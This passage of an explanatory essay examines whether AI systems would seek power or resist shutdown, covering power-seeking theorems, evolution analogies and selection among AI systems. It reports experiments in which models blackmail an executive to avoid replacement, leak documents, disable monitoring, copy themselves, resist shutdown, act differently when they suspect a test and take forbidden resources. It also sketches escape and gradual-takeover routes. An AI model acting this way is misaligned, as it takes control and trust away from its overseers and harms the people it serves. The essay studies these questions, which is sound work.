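He calls one objection *premise shifting*. The theorem concerns agents that avoid being switched off. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop a machine that already wanted to disempower humanity, but not why it would want to. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense. The objection is correct, but a machine that resists shutdown to pursue an ordinary goal could do serious harm without wanting to disempower humanity.

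In his objection about *threat durability*, he replaces the "off" room with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the robot can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has nine such states and the corridor still has three rooms, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland three times in four. By the theorem's logic, designers could make most agents settle harmlessly in Dreamland by adding sheep. Turner's defenders could answer that a clever agent would see that the sheep are all much the same. But they would then have to say which differences matter to the agent, and the theorem doesn't specify that. The objection shows that counting outcomes is not enough, though it doesn't show that Dreamland would work.

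The most important objection is that rearranged goals are *motivationally inert*. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but they don't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, even though three-quarters of rearranged goals favour the corridor, we can conclude little about a robot whose goals came from a particular course of training.

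Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that training will probably turn out well enough. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sound moral reasons. But a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a task. One of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack also objected at first.

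### What Turner now says

Turner has joined the critics of how people use his theorems. He has written that the 2021 paper strongly commits the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent pursues. In his later view, reward is more like a chisel that shapes a network during training, and the trained network may pursue something else. In a footnote to a later version of the paper, Turner and his colleagues concede that reward functions only sometimes describe a trained agent's goals. Chess, where the only reward is for winning, comes close to being such a case.

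Thorstad mentions an experiment in which an agent's goals differed from its reward. Researchers trained the agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. We would learn little about such an agent's goals by drawing its reward at random.

Turner still likes the theorems and thinks they are informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences, such as the number of diamonds produced. But he was reluctant to share the 2022 extension because he thought it would encourage misguided worries about machines that maximise a single quantity.

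### Tendency, default or near-certainty

Someone who thinks capable machines will almost certainly seek power could cite Tarsney's strongest result, but it applies only if a position extends an agent's options in every direction and the agent has no aversion to seeking power. Nobody has proved that the result holds generally. If it did, almost any goal would produce a drive-like pursuit of power, and the critics' view that drives need evolution would be plainly wrong.

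The claim that machines will seek power by default, unless designers prevent it, contradicts Zador and LeCun's flat prediction that an AI would not want to take over. The theorems support the claim only if training resembles a random draw of goals and real decisions resemble the fork. Thorstad and Turner's later work give good reasons to doubt that training resembles a random draw, but they have not shown that it reliably avoids goals that favour power. So neither the default claim nor the critics' prediction has been proved.

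The formal results still show that, among agents that plan ahead and care about distinct long-run outcomes, more of the possible goals favour keeping options open than giving them up. Tarsney says that, where the stakes are this high, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, although his proofs don't supply that figure. None of the proofs depend on ancestors, offspring or natural selection, so they undermine the premise that only evolution could give a machine a reason to survive. They don't refute Pinker's most careful claim, that no law forces an intelligent agent to seek power, since one goal in four still leads the robot to the "off" room. Whether a real machine has one of those goals depends on how people train it.

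## Is training an AI like evolution?

Both sides appeal to evolution. Pinker, LeCun and Zador expect machines to have no survival instinct because machines did not evolve. Writers who expect an AI takeover compare training to evolution. In their view, both processes keep whatever works, and no one designs the goals that result. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, but humans became intelligent enough to invent contraception and used it to avoid reproducing.

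The two sides are answering different questions, so both could be right. The critics explain where the survival instinct came from, while the other side asks how well a creature's wants match the standard that shaped it. A machine could come out of training with no survival instinct and still want something its developers never intended. The comparison with evolution therefore supports only the prediction of unintended goals. To argue that a machine would also resist shutdown, defenders of the comparison still need the instrumental reasoning of Omohundro and Bostrom.

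### Sweet food and contraception

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), gives the most exact version of the comparison. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches among possible plans or outputs for those that score well by an objective stored inside the system. A training program is an optimiser because it searches for *weights*, the network's internal numerical settings, that do well at a task. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a design that works was done by a person.

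Like the bottle cap, a trained network may do its job without searching for anything. But if a task rewards planning, training could produce a network that makes plans of its own and ranks them. The training process and the network would then both be optimisers, each with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the score used in training the *base objective*, and the standard by which the network ranks its plans the *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective.

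In one of their examples, a program trains an agent to find its way through mazes and rewards it for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, and training does not favour either. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will still navigate skilfully, but to the furniture instead of the door.

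Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the same gap with evolution. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more copies of an organism's genes, whether through its own offspring or its relatives, a standard biologists call *inclusive genetic fitness*. Plants meet it by following fixed rules, but human brains make plans, and few people plan to spread their genes. Some decide not to have children, which is a poor choice by that standard. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this only "an evocative analogy" that serves partly to prove that such a mismatch is possible, and they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

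Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely far more on the comparison with evolution, which supports a central step in their book's argument. The book argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

1. For millions of years, natural selection judged our ancestors by a single standard, genetic fitness.
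2. It did not give them a wish for genetic fitness. It gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food and a desire for sex, which led to fitness in the conditions of the time.
3. Technology later separated these desires from their results. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of Oreos and Doritos, which satisfy tastes that once led people to eat healthily. Contraception did the same for sex.
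4. Developers also select AIs by results, without knowing what structures inside the network produce them. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the role of AI developers is that of natural selection and not that of an engineer.
5. A trained AI will therefore want various things that went along with good scores during training, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.
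6. A much more capable AI will have new options, as people did once they had technology. It will use them to get what it wants, even where this no longer helps anyone else.

The supplement adds that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, even one with no parallel in biology. A difference in some detail between evolution and training therefore doesn't refute the conclusion. But this also means that evolution can't be the main evidence for the conclusion, which needs evidence from training itself.

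### Matching the parts

Developers train nearly all modern networks by *gradient descent*. A program calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would improve or worsen the network's score, then moves each weight slightly in the better direction. Natural selection involves no such calculation, but its average effect can be the same.

Suppose that half the microbes in a pond swim at 10 units of speed and half at 12, and that the slow ones leave 1.9 offspring on average and the fast ones 2.1. If the offspring swim exactly as fast as their parents, the average speed in the next generation is (10 × 1.9 + 12 × 2.1) ÷ 4 = 11.05, up from 11. The same increase comes from a general rule:

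change in average trait = variance × extra offspring per unit of the trait ÷ average offspring.

Here that is 1 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05. The trait moves in the direction that increases reproduction, and it moves further when the advantage is larger, as a weight does in gradient descent. Buckman argues more generally in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, evolution behaves like gradient descent in the limit. He compares training to evolution, and a finished model's use of examples in its prompt to an animal's learning during its life.

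The mathematical resemblance does not settle what a trained network is most like in biology. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks it resembles a person who has learned things, not a species that has evolved. The two comparisons match the parts of training as follows.

| Part of AI training | Counterpart for Hubinger and colleagues | Counterpart for Pope |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | None | Genome |
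| Gradient descent | Natural selection | Learning during one person's life |
| Training score | Genetic fitness | Rewards and prediction errors in the brain |
| Trained weights | Brain | Connections between neurons |
| Use in new situations | People in the modern world | The same person somewhere new |

### Pope's case against the comparison

*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (Pope, 2022) starts with the difference between what evolution changes and what gradient descent changes. Evolution changes genes, which build a brain that acquires its values by learning from experience. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that produces the behavior. Pope adds that researchers can study, and even experiment on, billions of examples of human learning, whereas the human species evolved only once. In predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, he put about 60% of the weight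 on human learning and about 4% on evolution. He later moved much of the weight to experiments on AI itself.

He also argues that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness. Nobody in the Stone Age had the concept, so people could not vary in how much they valued it. In the microbe formula, a trait with zero variance does not change, however useful it would have been. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed the same problem, writing that a desire for genetic fitness would have needed an innate model of DNA, since early humans could not learn about DNA from their surroundings. A language model does not face this obstacle, because it learns about human welfare from the text it trains on. Training can then attach a motive to that concept, although learning the concept does not by itself give the model the motive.

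Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a separate objection to the examples of ice cream and contraception. The risk argument treats the ancestral world as training and the modern world as *deployment*, the period when people use a finished system. But people born today never learned from the ancestral world, so Pope describes the two as separate training runs, in which similar brains learned from different experiences. Two networks trained on different data should differ more than one network does when it meets a new situation, so the contrast between ancient and modern people exaggerates how far a trained AI will stray.

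In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that people learn to want more ice cream because eating it activates their innate reward circuits. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour, but admits that this is not easy, because they often use a second network to give the rewards and don't know exactly what it favours. Another difficulty is that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the developer rewards only the right behaviour, as in the red door example.

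In the *sharp left turn* scenario, an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had built before. Pope attributes the human leap to the fact that, under evolution, most of what each animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, even one part in 10,000 of that learning would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model. Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly by helping with AI research, but through a different mechanism, which people could study in advance. The essay won a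 $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

In *AI Is Easy to Control*, Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, use this contrast to predict that people will be able to control AI. Parents have to influence a child's brain from outside, by example, reward and punishment, and most children still turn out fairly well. Developers can adjust every weight directly, run the same test thousands of times and choose what to reward. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," Pope and Belrose write. They put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 1%.

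### How much can a genome hold?

Zador (2019) calculates how indirectly evolution shapes a brain by comparing the information in the human genome with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. His paper, *A critique of pure learning*, was published a few weeks before his article with LeCun.

- The genome has about 3 billion chemical letters. There are four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes.
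- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
- Naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹.
- A full list of connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes.

The list is about 600,000 times too big for the genome's 6 billion bits, a gap Zador rounds to a factor of a million. Even if the whole genome described nothing but wiring, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 connections. It must instead contain rules for growing a brain, just as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to describe a grid of any size. Zador calls this compression the *genomic bottleneck*. The worm *C. elegans* could do without it, since a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons needs only about 90,000 bits and its genome holds about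 200 million.

The calculation mostly supports Pope's argument. Evolution could pass on information about survival only through the genome, which has limited capacity, while gradient descent can adjust each of a network's weights separately. That limit, which AI training doesn't have, may explain much of people's indifference to genetic fitness.

It gives much less support to Zador and LeCun's claim that machines will not want to survive, because a small genome can still carry a drive. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, trained a network of about 2,000 weights to act as a genome and generate the connections of a network of about 600,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits. The generated network recognised 94% of the digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one and 10%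 for guessing. The compression was 322-fold, far below 600,000-fold, and the task was easy. But drives may not need much wiring, since firing 800 cells was enough to make Sternson's mice eat.

Zador's paper also blurs the critics' distinction between evolution and training. Animals are born with much of their behaviour, while an artificial network usually starts with random weights, so its training has to do the work of both evolution and learning. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for one common kind of training as "supervised learning." If that is right, training might give an AI the sort of lasting tendency that evolution gives animals, even though no AI has evolved.

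### Is learning a more comforting comparison?

Pope accepts that people don't simply pursue whatever trained them. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuits to the maximum but killed a beloved relative, because they have come to care about the relative and not about the reward signal. Yudkowsky and Soares's slogan, that you don't get what you train for, therefore still holds when AI training is compared to human learning instead of evolution, but the result will probably be less strange. Pope expects a person's values to resemble the experiences they found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs would not use great power to wipe dogs out.

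In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes doubts that human upbringing shows that AI is easy to train. He says that children become kind mainly because evolution gave them innate social drives, and that parents deserve about as much credit for this as for their children's four-chambered hearts. Nobody knows exactly how those drives work, so developers can't copy them into a machine, which would lack humans' kind instincts as well as their aggressive ones.

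Byrnes finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible for AI trained like today's language models, though he finds some pessimistic accounts plausible too. He thinks the claims fail for a machine that learns continually from reward, as a brain does. Pope and Belrose argue that gradient descent would remove a secret murder plot, because the network could use the same circuits to improve its performance. Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. A defence of the essay in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* argues, in reply to critics, that the essay's case rests on developers' ability to adjust a system's insides directly, which gives them better control even if they don't understand how the system works. That control may still be incomplete, and only experiments can show how complete it is.

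Other replies concern what we can infer from evolution. Pope says that once we know why human evolution went as it did, and that the cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution as evidence about AI altogether. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same rule would throw out nearly every historical comparison whose causes we understand. The objection is fair, but a comparison gets weaker as its causes turn out not to apply, and Pope has shown that several of them don't apply to AI.

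An opposite objection is that humans are a success by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence enormously increased human numbers, and that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproduction, we should find the ruins of civilisations that died out that way. Only one species has built cities, however, so the lack of such ruins is weak evidence. Birth rates have also fallen below replacement level in more than half the world's countries, so human success by this standard may not last. The objection is still right that the species used as the standard example of failure has eight billion living members.

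*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, proposes that training is closer to breeding dogs than to natural selection, because breeders decide which behaviour succeeds. It also argues that human learning is the better match in another respect, because learning and gradient descent both adjust the mind that is acting. Natural selection, selective breeding, human learning and gradient descent compare as follows.

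| Process | Adjusts the acting mind directly | People choose what succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No |
| Selective breeding | No | Yes |
| Human learning | Yes | Only partly |
| AI training | Yes | Yes |

Both differences between AI training and natural selection should make unintended goals less likely, but neither rules them out, since a developer who chooses to reward doors may also reward redness without noticing. According to the same reply, superintelligent dogs might replace people with better owners, however affectionate the dogs were. Evolution is therefore best used as Hubinger and colleagues used it, as proof that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. We can't infer from it how often that happens when people choose the rewards.

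### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, makes a more literal argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He thinks that AI systems are already evolving. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes or living things:

- *variation*: individuals differ in their traits
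- *inheritance*: descendants resemble the individuals they came from
- *differences in success*: some variants survive or multiply more than others because of their traits

AI systems meet all three. Companies offer competing models, each new version builds on earlier ones, and customers and investors keep some lines going while others disappear. Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, and that competition will put the same pressure on AI. He argues that companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that don't, and that the most effective agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

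An AI can be "selfish" in his sense without having selfish feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans." An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs counts as selfish, whatever its motives, because it reduces human control.

Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use have a trait that makes them harder to replace, such as arranging a company's files in a way only they can follow. If their numbers grow 10% faster each month than those of other agents, they will make up about half of all agents after four years. This can happen even if no agent wants to survive and no customer prefers the trait. But the result depends entirely on the 10% advantage, which customers could remove if they noticed the problem.

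A milder form of this selection has already happened. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model many users had grown attached to, and restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. GPT-4o lasted longer because people liked it, as a popular song does. Such selection can favor charm and flattery, but it doesn't require the model to have a drive.

### The reply from domestication

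The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. Boudry (2025) summarises it in an essay of the same name. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that the conditions are minimal. Dog breeding meets them too, and most breeds are friendly because breeders keep aggressive dogs from reproducing. In Boudry's view, only blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, tends to produce selfishness.

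Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry considers present AI clearly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and produced it by itself. Companies also generally try to remove behaviour that harms or offends users.

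Boudry also denies that fierce competition between companies makes their products aggressive. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too. He expects governments in an arms race to want powerful AI, but not AI that might turn on them.

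The examples are weaker than the argument about breeding. Passengers die when an airliner crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a careful airline, but the harm from a reckless AI might fall mostly on people who never bought it. Boudry credits the safety of nuclear power mainly to public fear, which led to strict regulation, so that example shows the effect of political pressure more than of competition.

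Breeding can also go wrong in ways that Boudry's rule does not allow for. A hen in a crowded cage can lay more eggs by bullying the others away from the food, so breeding from the best individual layers can favour aggressive hens. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir bred instead from the cages that did best as a group. Yearly deaths fell from 68% to 9% from one generation to the next, and egg production rose sharply. The farmer controls reproduction under both methods, so that control is not enough to produce peaceful hens.

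Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters." This limits domestication more than Boudry allows. For centuries, farmers in Asia weeded their rice fields by hand, and the weeds that most resembled rice survived. One kind of barnyard grass now looks so much like young rice that even an experienced farmer can miss it. Careful human selection produced this weed, though nobody wanted it. In the same way, developers who remove every AI that misbehaves during tests may end up with AIs that behave well in general or only during tests.

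Boudry acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the fear of death from cattle and pigs, which still struggle when someone tries to kill them. He thinks AI could avoid this fear because it doesn't start from a wild animal with that instinct. But language models are trained on human writing, which might give them a similar starting point.

### When people stop choosing

Boudry and Hendrycks agree about one case, in which superintelligent AIs compete in a truly Darwinian world where the most ruthless survive and multiply. Boudry thinks such AIs might well evolve a lust for dominance and resist shutdown. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes new robots. Friederich, who worries more than Boudry about AI in general, became less worried about this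 risk while working on the paper.

Human control over selection on AI could weaken in several ways, even if nobody builds such a park. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* points out that evolution is a physical process, so selection on AI is not confined to the training algorithm. Anything that makes some versions last longer or spread further than others also selects among them, including customers' habits and the cost of switching.

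An AI might copy itself to computers that its developers don't control, much as a domestic animal can go feral. Escape alone would not be enough for rapid evolution, because digital copies can be exact, and a population of identical copies has no variation for selection to act on. To evolve rapidly, the system would have to change as it spread and keep obtaining computing power while people tried to stop it.

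People might also keep the formal right to choose but be unable to use it. A company that declines to use an effective but untrustworthy agent may lose business to one that accepts it. Hendrycks fears this situation most. A law that binds every competitor could restore the choice, as safety rules do in aviation, but only if inspectors can detect the bad trait. Otherwise, selection will favour agents that pass inspection, even if they have the trait.

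The most gradual route is through AI development itself. Boudry observes that some systems already improve themselves without direct supervision, but that people still decide which AIs to develop and release. Developers could give up those decisions step by step, first letting a model write its successor's training tasks, then grade the results, then recommend which version to keep. If people approved the recommendations without being able to check them, the model's judgement would determine which AIs had descendants. If domestication depends on who controls reproduction, those AIs would no longer be domesticated, even if they had never left the company's computers.

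## Do current AI systems try to preserve themselves?

A model that helped choose its own successor would be more worrying if it also tried to keep itself in use. Since late 2024, researchers have tested for this by giving released models a chance to avoid shutdown or take resources without permission. The researchers want to measure *propensity*, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do.

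A model might avoid shutdown only because, like Russell's coffee robot, it can't finish its task while it is off. Or it might have a drive to stay on, whatever its task. Russell's argument predicts the first, while the critics' argument about evolution is mainly a reason to doubt the second. Behaviour is good evidence of a drive if it meets three conditions.

1. It appears without prompting. Nobody tells the model to protect itself or to reach a goal at any cost.
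2. It persists across tasks, including tasks that staying in operation does nothing to help.
3. It appears even at a cost to the task. The model does its assigned work worse, or abandons it, to get what it seeks.

Hunger in a mouse meets all three criteria. A mouse looks for food without instructions, does so in any cage, and will leave other activities to eat. Behaviour that fails these criteria can still be dangerous, since a machine that blocks its shutdown to finish a job is just as hard to stop as one that has a drive to survive.

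### A goal to pursue at all costs

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the first widely discussed experiments in December 2024. In some of them, a model with an assigned goal read a simulated company's documents and found a plan to shut it down or replace it. A few models tried to disable their monitoring software or copy themselves to another computer. These responses were rare. OpenAI's safety report on o1, one of the models tested, gave rates of 5% for disabling the monitoring and 2% for attempted copying.

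Geoffrey Hinton told a similar story at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. He said that researchers told a chatbot they would replace it, then found that it had copied itself to the other server. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down." Quanta Magazine objected that Apollo had instructed the chatbot to care. Apollo gave it the goal of spreading renewable energy, said that nothing else mattered, and told it to succeed "at all cost." A company email then explained why the shutdown would defeat this goal and how the chatbot could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had based his remarks on a paragraph in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4.

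Quanta's objection shows that Apollo's result fails the first condition, so it is not evidence of a wish to survive. The objection does not answer Hinton's argument that a capable agent will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The models that tried to copy themselves did what that argument predicts, though with heavy encouragement. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classifies Apollo's tests as "strongly nudged" and as evidence of capability, not propensity.

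### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic misalignment*, which reports experiments with 16 models from several companies. The model managed the email at a fictional firm. From the messages it could learn that an executive planned to replace it later that day and was hiding an affair. In one version the model had an assigned goal, serving American interests, which the firm was abandoning. In another it had no assigned goal, and the messages said that its replacement would have the same priorities. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model and counted how often the model tried blackmail.

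| Model | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model resorted to blackmail. In another scenario, the model read messages guaranteeing that it would keep its position, but its goal still conflicted with the firm's. All 16 models leaked confidential documents, at rates from 4% to 100%, so a model can do harm for the sake of a goal even when it faces no threat.

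Quanta's explanation fits the last column of the table less well, because nobody had told those models to pursue anything at all costs. In their written reasoning, some models argued that they had served the firm well, so replacing them must be a mistake. Others questioned the claim that the new model had the same priorities, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects that the behaviour came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the firm's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

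Of the 2025 results, this one comes closest to showing a drive, but it meets only the first condition, and only for some models. Seven of the 16 models tried blackmail in 6% of runs or fewer when they faced replacement alone. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero in those runs, so its blackmail depended almost entirely on the assigned goal. The experiment also used only one story, and the models gave up none of their assigned work by blackmailing.

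The main criticism of the study is that its scenario was artificial. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote it to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they left the models no honest way to object. The company says that models generally preferred ethical means when any were available.

The models may also have recognised a test. The researchers ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 first had to decide whether the situation was real. It answered that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and tried blackmail in 55.1% of those. It answered that it was in a test in 64.8% of runs, and tried blackmail in 6.5% of those. Anthropic infers that artificial tests may understate the danger. But the question itself seems to have changed the model's behaviour. Even if Claude had tried blackmail in every run in which it gave no verdict, the overall rate would have been at most 30%,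 far below the 86% or more in the table. Since one added question can cut the rate by more than half, the rate in these tests is weak evidence of how often a model would try blackmail in real use.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95% of the time.

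Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive study of its kind. The basic result does not surprise him, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task, and the models had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He is more interested in the effect of clearer instructions. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that it should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its work, and fell to 2% only when they said that the instruction took priority over everything else.

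Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be a catastrophe. First, nothing harmful depended on the maths problems. Second, one study of one task is weak evidence for a general claim. Third, most of the resistance came from one model, Grok 4. Fourth, other researchers removed the resistance by making the instructions even clearer. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because Grok 4 stood out only when the models were told to accept shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted almost every time, and people who deploy an agent may not think to include it.

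Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, built a similar test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in its answers early.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives without warning | 7% |
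| The model knows beforehand that it should accept shutdown | 84% |
| It also knows how to comply, and that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| It also learns that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied in all 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were unsure which of two instructions to put first. Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted largely to finish the task. Gemini also wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. The researchers compare this to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking a key will end the game early may assume that the real challenge is to take it anyway.

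The fourth and fifth conditions test most directly for a survival drive. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it learned that it would be wiped, and should still have resisted after finishing its work, but Gemini did neither. The result in the fifth condition also matches LeCun's 2019 reply to Russell that the coffee robot has no motive to avoid shutdown once it has delivered the coffee. The first row, however, fits Russell's argument, because the model had an unfinished job that shutdown threatened.

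Readers disputed how reassuring the DeepMind analysis is. One of the researchers distinguished *narrow* instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, from a *general* tendency to preserve itself, learned in training. He thought the tests gave no evidence of the general tendency, and that people can largely manage the narrow kind by telling a model which instruction takes priority. A reader replied that the distinction makes little difference to the risk, because a model that works out in every task that survival would help will behave much like one that has a constant drive to survive. The reader added that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance.

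Researchers disagree about whether plain-language limits will still work as models get better at long tasks. If the limits do still work, a model without a general drive to preserve itself is much safer than one with such a drive, because one clear rule can override its reasons for resisting shutdown. The DeepMind team does not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's wording worked less well.

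### Ordinary work with a forbidden shortcut

The 2024 and 2025 tests put models in dramatic situations, which may have led them to play a role. In March 2026 Mia Hopman and colleagues instead studied realistic work that offered a model chances to preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the models rarely schemed (secretly pursued their own goals), but how often they did so depended heavily on phrases in the instructions that encouraged them to act independently. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the instructions did not stress the importance of reaching the goal. Businesses almost never include such phrases in their instructions.

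The most informative study of this kind, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, appeared in May 2026. They gave ten models seven office tasks on a computer, such as submitting a job before a deadline or keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as spending another team's credits, overriding maintenance controls or keeping a machine running after its scheduled end. The instructions never mentioned the shortcut, so the model had to find it among the files and tools.

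Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. That makes 210 trials per version and 1,680 in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1%.

| Version | Shortcuts taken in 210 trials |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut; approved procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but somebody is watching | 6 |
| Rules are vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden; the task is critical | 4 |
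| Same, with the stakes described as existential | 3 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden; approved procedure blocked | 37 |

The 5.1% covers 86 cases, including 18 in which the rules allowed the shortcut and 14 in which they were vague, so it is not exactly a rate of rule-breaking. In the five versions with a clear ban, the models took the shortcut in 54 of 1,050 trials, which is also 5.1%. But 37 of those 54 cases came from the version in which the approved procedure could not work. When the procedure could work, the models broke a clear rule in about 2% of trials.

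Blocking the approved procedure had by far the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the models that the outcome was critical had no effect. This suggests that a model's options matter more than the urgency of its instructions, though in this version cheating could only help a model that also had an effective way around the obstacle. In one case, a safe reduction in service still left a budget 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would settle the matter later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

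Comparing the useful and useless shortcuts tests whether models want extra resources or control for their own sake. The rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, so obedience can't explain a difference between them. A model with a drive to gather resources should sometimes take them even when they don't help with the task, while a model that wants them only as a means should leave them alone. The models took the useful shortcut 17 times and the useless one once, which is strong evidence that they sought resources as a means and not because of a drive. However, the tasks were short and mostly unconnected, and a tendency to store up resources for later might appear only in an agent that keeps working for weeks.

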